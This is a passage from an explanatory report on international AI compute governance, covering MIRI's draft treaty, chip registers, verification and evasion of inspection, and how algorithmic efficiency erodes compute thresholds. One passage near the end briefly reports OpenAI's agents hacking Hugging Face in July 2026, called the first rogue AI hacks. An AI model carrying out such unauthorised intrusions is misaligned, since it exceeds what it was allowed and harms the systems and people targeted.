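The draft describes three ways that advances in AI methods could undermine its limits on chips and training. Steady improvements would force the CTB to keep lowering both the training thresholds and the 16-chip floor, until it had to monitor home computers. A sudden discovery could make the limits too high without warning. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. Finally, someone might find an entirely different approach to AI that needs few chips, in which case controlling chips would achieve very little.

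The restrictions cover four kinds of work:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly increase ability or dramatically reduce the compute it takes
- methods for training across scattered computers, or for evading the thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted if it doesn't advance general AI abilities. A division of the CTB decides which restricted projects may go ahead under supervision and which are forbidden. The ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing forbidden work.

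Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. International inspectors could interview scientists, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get asylum if they needed it. The whitelist also helps expose forbidden research, because an unfamiliar method in a licensed run is evidence that someone has been doing it.

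The draft argues that the number of people to watch is manageable. It puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) acknowledged that verifying compliance is difficult. Interviews at big companies wouldn't find a project on an alternative kind of AI, which the draft concedes might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

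The words "significantly" and "dramatically" leave a lot to the CTB's judgement, and researchers often can't tell in advance whether a method for one application will work generally. In the United States, a ban on publication would also face a constitutional challenge. The closest American precedent is the rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the doctrine was lawful.

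The most damaging objection is that AI systems can now do some of the research. The draft counts human researchers, and its verification plan assumes, as the team judged in August 2025, that existing models can't contribute much to building superintelligence. MIRI accepts that research restrictions would be harder to verify if models capable of AI research became widespread. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, so the assumption already looks doubtful. Inspectors at declared facilities would have to check what existing models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones, and they couldn't check either on a cluster they hadn't found.

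Even so, leaving research unrestricted would be worse for this plan. Each improvement in algorithms shortens the time a fixed compute limit stays effective, so even a partly effective research ban would make the limit last longer. How much longer depends on how fast algorithms improve and how much of that progress comes from work the inspectors can see.

### Whether it would hold

When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A in 2026, it objected that even governments that accepted the limits might not keep to them for decades. Plan A is a proposal to slow AI development through a deal with China. The group calls a complete shutdown "Plan S", a label people also use for MIRI's agreement. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commentary from July 2026, the group sympathises with a shutdown but doesn't recommend one, because it expects such a deal to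 be unstable and hard to win support for. In an online discussion, a defender of Plan A said that agreements of this sort had often broken down in the group's war games.

The defender also objected that a shutdown would slow safety research on modern AI. The agreement allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and researchers could keep studying existing models, but they couldn't train more capable ones to test whether their methods still worked. MIRI's researchers think slower research is worth accepting, since they doubt that companies could safely use advanced AI to solve the problem of controlling AI.

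Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted it would work as written. He expects people who use AI to work on safety to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He thinks it would be better if the attempt produced evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to a shutdown. Supporters of Plan A and supporters of a shutdown therefore agree on much of what to do first.

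MIRI's draft is designed to make leaving the agreement very unattractive. A country must give 12 months' notice and, before it leaves, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build superintelligence, other countries may take "Protective Actions" against it, from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, they must first try measures such as sanctions, and they must explain publicly what they are attacking and what would make them stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules.

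These threats might keep a small country in the agreement. If China or the United States left, the other would have to decide whether to bomb the data centres of a nuclear power. It would have little reason to trust a promise not to retaliate from a country that had just withdrawn. The draft acknowledges that sanctions didn't stop North Korea. It mentions stronger options, such as letting each power remotely disable the other's chips, but doesn't adopt them.

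The articles also contain no conditions for ending the ban. The researchers suggest some elsewhere, including a record of safety researchers solving such problems over several years, but the council would have to agree that they had been met. One government could therefore keep the ban long after the other thought it safe to lift, which would give the second government a strong reason to leave.

### The six stages

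MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once. An appendix to the agreement sketches a route in six stages, as an illustration and not a recommendation.

| Stage | What the countries do | Rules on chips and training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China renounce first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin research on verification | They track chips at home and make limited declarations |
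| 2 | They open secure channels and make confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems | They disclose data centre locations and capacities, and give notice of large training runs |
| 3 | They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used | The licence and the ban are under negotiation |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect | Licences, the ban, monitored facilities and research restrictions all apply |
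| 5 | Researchers work on controlling superintelligence, and governments on unemployment, misuse and concentrated power | The agreement remains in force, with changes as circumstances require |
| 6 | The world builds superintelligence safely | The appendix leaves the rules open |

No stage in this sequence consists of licensing and registration alone. A basic form of registration begins in the first stage, and in the second it is combined with notification, but without the power to refuse a run. Licensing begins only in the fourth, together with the ban, the monitored facilities and the limits on research. The appendix treats the third stage as preparation for the full agreement, though two governments could agree on a register and licences during that stage and stop there.

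In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. It resembles a small part of stage two but does not include the disclosures. MIRI thinks a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could make governments move much faster.

A slow start would make the final agreement weaker. Developers could keep training larger models throughout the first three stages. The agreement exempts models that predate it, so people could still use all of them after the ban began. According to the commentary, the more capable these models are, the harder it will be to check that nobody is using them for dangerous work, and such checks might eventually become impossible.

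## How a chip register would be built and checked

Nearly every plan described so far calls for a record of who holds AI chips, but most give little detail on how governments would compile or verify it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central database with an entry for each chip. The manufacturer would give the chip a unique identifier and register it. The entry would then record the chip's owner, its location, the owner's stated use for it, and every later transfer.

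Suppose the register lists 10,000 H100s at a data centre in Texas. An inspector would want to know whether the owner has other chips it hasn't declared, whether these 10,000 are in Texas, and what they are computing. A well-checked register could show how many chips the owner has and where they are, but a training licence depends on what the chips are computing, which inspectors have to check separately.

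Two studies cover verification in detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates dozens of methods by feasibility and development time. It assumes that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars to avoid getting caught. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and examines which measures would fail first if dangerous training came to need fewer chips.

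### New chips

New chips are the easiest to register because few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC, the main manufacturer, also dominates the packaging that joins the chips to their memory. Three firms make the memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a basic register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each company that handled a chip would sign for it, and if the chip went missing, the last company to sign would be responsible.

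Koopmanschap and Barten expect a chip register to work with today's supply chain. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at the few factories that make frontier chips, and nobody can yet build such a factory in secret.

But a factory's records can be wrong if it doesn't know who is really buying its chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s that American rules are supposed to keep out of China, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A register based only on sales records would have listed many of these chips under the wrong owner, so someone has to check that each chip arrives where the buyer said it would.

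### Chips already sold

For chips sold before an agreement, the register would start with owners' declarations, which investigators would check against sales records, company documents and building permits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has used such methods to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

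Knowing who owns the chips isn't enough to locate them. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has identified the facilities that house just 15% or so of the chips. To find the rest, inspectors would have to look for the buildings, mainly by their cooling equipment and power use.

A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has to remove the same amount of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A building with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning and use about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, of which there are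 millions.

How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. The times in the table assume, as before, that an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. The last column uses the 10^27 FLOP limit from Anthony Aguirre's plan, discussed below.

| H100s at a hidden site | How easy the site is to spot | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 9½ months |
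| 10,000 | Usually visible from space, unless someone hides it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Looks much like other commercial buildings | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | No distinctive outward sign | 9½ months | 790 years |

A site with 1,000 chips could break a ban at 10^24 FLOP in a month without attracting much attention. MIRI's draft would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, and finding most of the small ones would require paper records and informants. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to enforce, since only an enormous hidden site could reach it within a year. Several sites working together would reach either limit sooner, however.

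Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as the amount of computation needed falls. They can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tries hard to conceal them, for example by disguising the cooling or generating its own power. But they acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips for reliable detection rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Whistleblowers might also help, though a small site has fewer employees who could report it.

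Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. This works well for chips made after the agreement starts, but helps much less with the million missing chips, which left the factory before anyone was tracking them.

### Where the chips are

The low-technology way to check where chips are is to send inspectors. They would visit declared data centres, compare a random sample of chips with the identifiers in the register, and arrange for cameras and guards at the exits after they leave. A fairly small sample can detect a large removal. If an owner had removed 5% of the chips, an inspector who checked 100 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner had removed only ten chips out of 10,000, the same check would probably find none missing.

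A chip can also prove its location remotely. A nearby server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Slow connections can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. The method's weak point is the key, because someone who extracted it could put it in another device near the server and move the real chip anywhere. H100s contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it is safe from a capable government.

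### What the chips are doing

Checking how an owner uses its chips is harder because training a model and serving it to customers use the same basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart describe an approach called "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs every job and proves enough of the entries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Their ratings, from November 2024, show how much readier the methods for counting and locating chips were than most of those for checking use:

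| What inspectors want to know | Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips, and where they are | A register of owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Whether the chips are there | Inspectors count chips and check identifiers | High | Under 1 year |
| Whether the chips are there | Timed replies to servers | High | 2–4 years |
| What they are doing | Slow connections between small groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
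| What they are doing | Comparing power use and network traffic with approved jobs | High | Under 2 years |
| What they are doing | Re-running parts of declared jobs | Medium | 1–5 years |
| What they are doing | A tamper-proof monitoring processor beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

Limiting the connections between groups of chips is the most practical way to check how the chips are used. Training across thousands of chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas 128 well-connected chips can serve a language model and send out only text. Inspectors could let each group of 128 communicate freely and limit the traffic between groups. They would need only suitable network equipment, cameras and visits, not access to the owner's code. But the method works only if training continues to need fast connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind work in which training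 with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth gave similar results.

Inspectors who measure only electricity use are easy to fool, because a government could disguise training as other work by running it 20% slower. It works better if inspectors first see the code for an approved job and record the pattern of power and network use it produces. They then need to look at the code again only if the pattern changes.

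Re-running part of the training would give inspectors much more detail. The developer would hand over saved copies of its model, its data and its settings, and a computer trusted by both sides would repeat small parts of the run to check whether the results matched. The two governments would first have to build a data centre that neither suspected of leaking secrets.

Undeclared work can go undetected even when the log is accurate. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP may involve 1.5 × 10^25 operations. A developer could falsely claim such repetition and use the extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP for something else. That is five times the level at which MIRI's draft forbids training.

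Koopmanschap and Barten worry less about declared chips than hidden ones because inspectors can switch off any declared facility they can't verify. This would stop a forbidden run, but it would also stop the chips' useful work, which might include running software for hospitals or banks. A government would often prefer to accept some doubt rather than shut a facility down. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't discuss how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is where most of the doubt would arise.

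### Licences carried by the chip

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips needed permission to keep working. Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, bases a plan for preventing superintelligence on this idea. Modern phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved software and lets an owner lock a stolen phone remotely. Aguirre would put similar features in AI chips and give control of them to a "governor", by default the company that sold the chip.

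The governor could check a chip's location by timing its replies and shut it down outside a permitted area. It could also limit the size of a cluster by giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. Finally, it could meter a chip's work by giving it an allowance of computation. The chip would count its own operations and stop at the limit unless the governor sent a signed message renewing the allowance, so the governor could stop a project by withholding that message.

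An allowance of 10^21 FLOP, for example, would last an H100 about a month. But 10,000 H100s, each with that allowance, could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in the same month. So the governor can't limit the size of a training run just by limiting each chip. It also has to control which chips work together, or track what they are computing.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar "Compute Pause Button", which international regulators could use to halt large training runs. They note that metering doesn't need an internet connection, since someone could deliver the renewal on a physical device. Manufacturers could add it to existing chips through a firmware update, perhaps within a year, but a skilled attacker could forge permissions or alter the firmware. For stronger protection, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors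 it. This would take several years to develop.

Chip licences are least effective for chips that the register misses, because someone running a secret cluster of older chips would have no reason to install the update. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, only Aguirre's plan and the Compute Pause Button have no measures for finding hidden facilities. New chips with built-in controls would gradually make the older chips less important, but hidden clusters could do a lot of training before then.

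### Aguirre's limits

In the appendixes to *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre suggests that the US government first order a pause on training runs above 10^27 FLOP and urge other countries to do the same. It could lift the pause if they refused. Within about a year, companies would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. Any fast-connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote governor to keep working.

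The United States and China would then negotiate an agreement with the other countries that can make advanced chips. A new agency, modelled on the IAEA, would receive reports of computation directly from the hardware. It could lower the 10^27 limit as algorithms improved or raise it if developers could guarantee safety. A separate speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would apply to running a finished model, which training thresholds don't cover.

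Registration at 10^25 FLOP is only notification. Permission to train depends on whether the system is expected to be highly capable, general and able to act on its own. If it is expected to have all three qualities, a national authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training started. A system with only two would need registration before training and approval before release. Developers of systems with all three would also be liable for any harm, whether or not they had been careless. Under these rules, regulators would have to judge a model's abilities before it existed, which is the problem compute thresholds were meant to avoid.

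The 10^27 limit was higher than the training compute of any model when Aguirre published the plan in February 2025. It is a thousand times MIRI's limit, but his rules for counting computation are stricter than the European Commission's:

- A fine-tuned model's total includes the training of the original model, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the data.
- A distilled model's total includes the training of the larger model it learned from.
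- Failed trials don't count if a person decided to discard them.

Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then another 2 × 10^26 to distil it into a smaller one. The Commission leaves out the larger model's training, so the smaller one would be well below 10^27. Aguirre counts both amounts, so the smaller model would total 1.1 × 10^27 and be illegal, which prevents companies from staying under the limit by splitting the compute between two models.

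The rule may count too much computation, however. It includes any computation that could have affected the final model, going back through earlier AI systems until a person has made a significant change. If each model learns from text written by the previous one, the total grows with every generation, even if the training runs stay the same size. Code written by an AI system might count as well. Developers and regulators would spend a lot of time arguing about which human changes were significant.

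Chips alone couldn't keep this count, because they have no record of who wrote the training data. The sealed processors described by Al Ramiah and colleagues could help by attaching a "receipt" to each intermediate result. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the random numbers at the start of training and add up the operations, but they would still need accurate records of where the data came from.

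### What exists in late 2026

Location checks are the furthest along. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration on H100s of location checks that use timed replies. According to NBC News, Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some requirements of the Chip Security Act, a proposed American law against chip smuggling. The act would require sellers to verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or timed signals.

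The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this. The bill had not become law by early December.

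If Congress passed the Chip Security Act, the United States would have a way to locate exported chips but not to license training. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A governor that meters a chip's permission to run is in effect a kill switch. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that the proposed methods for checking what chips are doing were not yet finished.

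### Chips in return for compliance

A register also needs governments to cooperate. Belfield's answer is to sell advanced chips only to countries that do, through four institutions that support one another:

- National regulators would begin with notification of frontier runs and might later require approval before training.
- An International AI Agency would set common standards, monitor compliance and help members share the benefits of AI.
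- Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency hadn't found compliant.
- A joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs.

The proposal is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. A country that failed the agency's checks could not buy chips until it complied. Belfield thinks the threat of a cutoff would last because chips are hard to stockpile. Better ones appear so often that a country without new supplies soon falls behind. Also, only a few countries, all friendly, control the supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

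This gives importers a strong reason to comply, but it puts little pressure on the United States. American companies design most of the chips, and the US government controls who may buy them. If the United States ignored the agency, US allies would have to refuse to make chips for the country they depend on for defence.

Belfield also expects the agency to include American allies but not China, because of mutual hostility and fears of espionage. That would leave out the country whose training runs matter most apart from the United States. He argues that the agreement would still be better for China than the existing export controls, since it would offer a way to regain access to chips. China's access has since become less clear-cut. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, while Congress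 is close to banning sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

The United States already uses access to chips as leverage, though for other reasons. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the government fears buyers there will pass the chips on. A Secure Chips Agreement could use the same export licences, with an added check on whether the buyer's country regulates training.

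### Sovereignty, secrets and surveillance

Belfield accepts that countries may resent the agreement as they resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets only a few states keep nuclear weapons. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, could object to outsiders judging their laws. He replies that export controls already restrict both countries and will probably continue, so they would gain from a system with published conditions.

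A chip with remote controls could need signatures from a "governor" to keep running. If the governor is an American seller, the US government could pressure it to shut down another country's data centres. Aguirre suggests that a chip could require signatures from several governors, say three out of five. No single government could then cut off a rival, but three together could, so China would want to know who the other four governors were.

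Companies and governments also have secrets to protect. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Belfield would limit visits to the largest clusters and have inspectors check randomly chosen chips for tampering without looking at anyone's models. This should be enough to verify a register. To verify a training licence, inspectors need to know what the chips are computing, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a government may guard that information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They hope re-running can eventually give inspectors a yes-or-no answer without revealing the code. Until then, inspectors will need more access wherever the technology falls short.

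The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law raises a security objection, comparing the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in backdoor for the government. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the chip, and almost nobody adopted it. Supporters of the act can answer that it requires only location checks, but Aguirre's plan needs a remote off-switch, which an enemy who stole the governor's keys could also use.

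Aguirre expects complaints about surveillance and concedes that national control of this kind looks a lot like nationalising computation. He replies that the rules would affect only a few large companies, that the governor would receive measurements of use but no data or models, and that anyone could inspect the monitoring software. These answers are fairly reassuring while reaching 10^18 FLOP/s takes 1,000 H100s. But he estimates that about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s can do the same work, and in time the rule might apply to individual chips. The agency would then have to monitor far more people, or raise the limit and let small clusters do more computing unsupervised.

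## Whether better algorithms make compute thresholds obsolete

Even perfect inspection would show only that a training run stayed below its threshold, not that the model is safe. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation, so a limit that blocks a dangerous model this year may let an equally dangerous one through a few years later. This objection applies to every plan with a compute threshold, and most of them give somebody the power to lower the limit for this reason.

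Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of training computation yields. If it grows by a factor g every year, then:

E = T × g^t

Here T is the threshold in FLOP, t is the number of years since negotiators chose it, and E is the computation developers would have needed at the start to match a model trained with T FLOP after t years. If T is 10^24 and g is 6, E is 6 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 3.6 × 10^25 after two. E reaches 10^26 after about 2.6 years, or about 4.2 years if g is 3.

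Negotiators can rearrange the formula to see how long a safety margin lasts:

t = log(M) ÷ log(g)

The margin M is the size of the smallest dangerous run divided by the threshold when the agreement starts. A hundredfold margin gives the 2.6 and 4.2 years above. A tenfold margin lasts only 15 months if g is 6, and 25 months if g is 3.

How much better algorithms weaken a compute threshold depends on what the threshold is for. A disclosure law like California's is meant to cover the leading models of the day. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, the leading models stay far above a fixed threshold, and the main problem for lawmakers is that unremarkable models cross it too. A treaty ban is harder to get right because it must keep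 every permitted model below a dangerous level of ability, whatever the leading companies are doing. Each gain in algorithmic efficiency allows more capable models to be trained under the limit, which reduces the margin of safety.

### How researchers estimate g

Researchers can't observe g directly. They have to compare a new model with what older methods would have needed to match it.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how AI companies probably measure gains in training efficiency. Suppose a company trained its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It has a scaling curve for its 2025 methods, showing how good a model they produce at each size of training run. According to the curve, the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model.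 Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of a factor of about 3.3 for the year.

Outside researchers don't have the companies' curves, so they fit a trend to many published models. Their estimates differ partly because they measure ability differently. The threefold figure that MIRI uses comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which measured how well models predict text. The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), also by Ho and colleagues, which combined scores from many tests.

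A researcher who looks only at pre-training error can miss progress that other measures show. According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had almost the same error at predicting text after pre-training. But they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

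Estimates of g also depend on the period they cover. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using data up to December 2025, found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two before that. The change came around April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An estimate based mostly on older models will miss this acceleration. But a faster rise in scores doesn't prove that g has risen by the same amount, because companies were also spending more on computation.

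Comparing just two models is a poor way to estimate g. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 128 on the index. DeepSeek-R1, released six months later, took about a tenth as much compute and scored 139. This pair alone would imply that efficiency grew about ninetyfold a year, far above any published estimate. The comparison is skewed because Llama wasn't the most efficient model of its time and R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.

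| g | Source | Time for efficiency to double | Time for 10^24 FLOP to do the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* | 9 months | 5 years |
| 3 | The 2024 estimate used by MIRI | 8 months | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 5 months | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Industry rumours mentioned by Davidson | 4 months | 2 years |

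Even the lowest of these rates would use up a hundredfold margin in five years. The disagreement still matters because a government planning a treaty needs to know whether it has two years or five.

### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to guess it. Anthropic partly disclosed its own on 4 December 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had written *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) to discuss how companies might slow development together. He and another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less.

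According to 机器之心, Kaplan said that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in AI ability over the past few years. He thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

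A rule about single runs doesn't stop a company from carrying out thousands of experiments, each far below the threshold, and using what it learns to make its next permitted run more effective. The threshold limits the size of the run but not g. McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The formula with a constant g would then overestimate how long a threshold lasts.

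The disclosure also casts some doubt on outsiders' estimates of g. If researchers think a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP when it took 10^26, they attribute to computation some progress that came from better methods. Overestimating by the same factor every year would not affect their estimate of g, but overestimating by a growing factor would make it too low.

### What this means for a treaty

Within hours, readers were discussing what the figure meant for international agreements. In the online post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most of the proposed frameworks that rely on verifying compute. The post used the AI Futures Project's Plan A as an example. As backslashN understood it, the plan would make advances in algorithms public because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than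 the planners assumed, a smaller, unwatched cluster becomes dangerous sooner. Another reader concluded that covert projects would be easier than was modelled for Plan A, so a pause couldn't last as long.

Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 chips or more, and 10,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in 289 days. In that time, a government with such a site could secretly train a model close to the best public models of 2026 if it had Anthropic's methods. Those methods are trade secrets, and without them the government would need years of its own experiments. Plan A would remove that obstacle by having every advance published.

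Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to the post that McCandlish had said "most" models. The largest, in Anthropic's Mythos and Fable series, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that later improvements had cut the requirement to a third. If so, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to reproduce Fable 5 and more to match Fable 5.2. Nesov also expected Anthropic's next big model, whose pre-training the company has postponed until January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

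These numbers are guesses, but the reading of McCandlish's sentence is correct. A threshold of 10^26 may still catch the strongest models, though it offers much less reassurance about next year. By Nesov's own figures, improvements made in 2026 would reduce the compute needed to train a model as good as Fable 5 to exactly 10^26, so even a slight further gain would take it below the threshold.

Nesov added that the effect on a treaty depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. It also depends on the treaty's threshold. Most of the Claude models of 2026 were at least a factor of ten below Aguirre's prohibition threshold of 10^27 FLOP, so his plan would have had to rely on its other rules. ControlAI would require a licence above 10^25, which probably covers many of these models, but "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean that some fall below the threshold. MIRI's ban starts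 at 10^24, a hundred times below the Californian threshold. The disclosure therefore most weakens the plans with high thresholds, which people had considered the moderate ones.

### The case for 10^25

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but SB 53, the Californian law with a compute threshold, didn't apply to the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The following month, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, told Pho's publication that the veto had been a mistake.

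According to IT之家, McCandlish warned that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models, and said that reliance on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He also said that Anthropic doesn't have other developers' training data, so he can't have known the size of OpenAI's run from his own company's records. A lower threshold might not be enough either, because a hack that injured nobody could fall outside parts of SB 53 whatever the size of the model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, as summarised by National Law Review, involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

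When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, the same as the European Union's threshold. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes its training is more efficient and so more of its models would exceed the new threshold. Anthropic deserves some credit for asking for a stricter rule on itself, though the announcement also promoted its engineering.

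Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help for a while, but at g = 6 efficiency gains would cancel this tenfold cut in about 15 months. California would need to make a similar cut in early 2028 and another in 2029.

The change would have very little effect on ordinary users under SB 53, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The effect would be much larger under a licensing treaty without such an exemption. A company with about 2,900 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and the training would cost about $10 million at the price MIRI assumes for smaller runs. A well-funded start-up could afford that but might not have the lawyers and safety staff to get a licence.

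California's rules for updating the definition favour a number of this kind. California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the points its annual review must consider. They include whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether somebody other than the developer can verify the result. A FLOP threshold does well on all of these, however low it goes. A test of the finished model's abilities fails the first one. (Some 2026 proposals would limit a different quantity altogether.)

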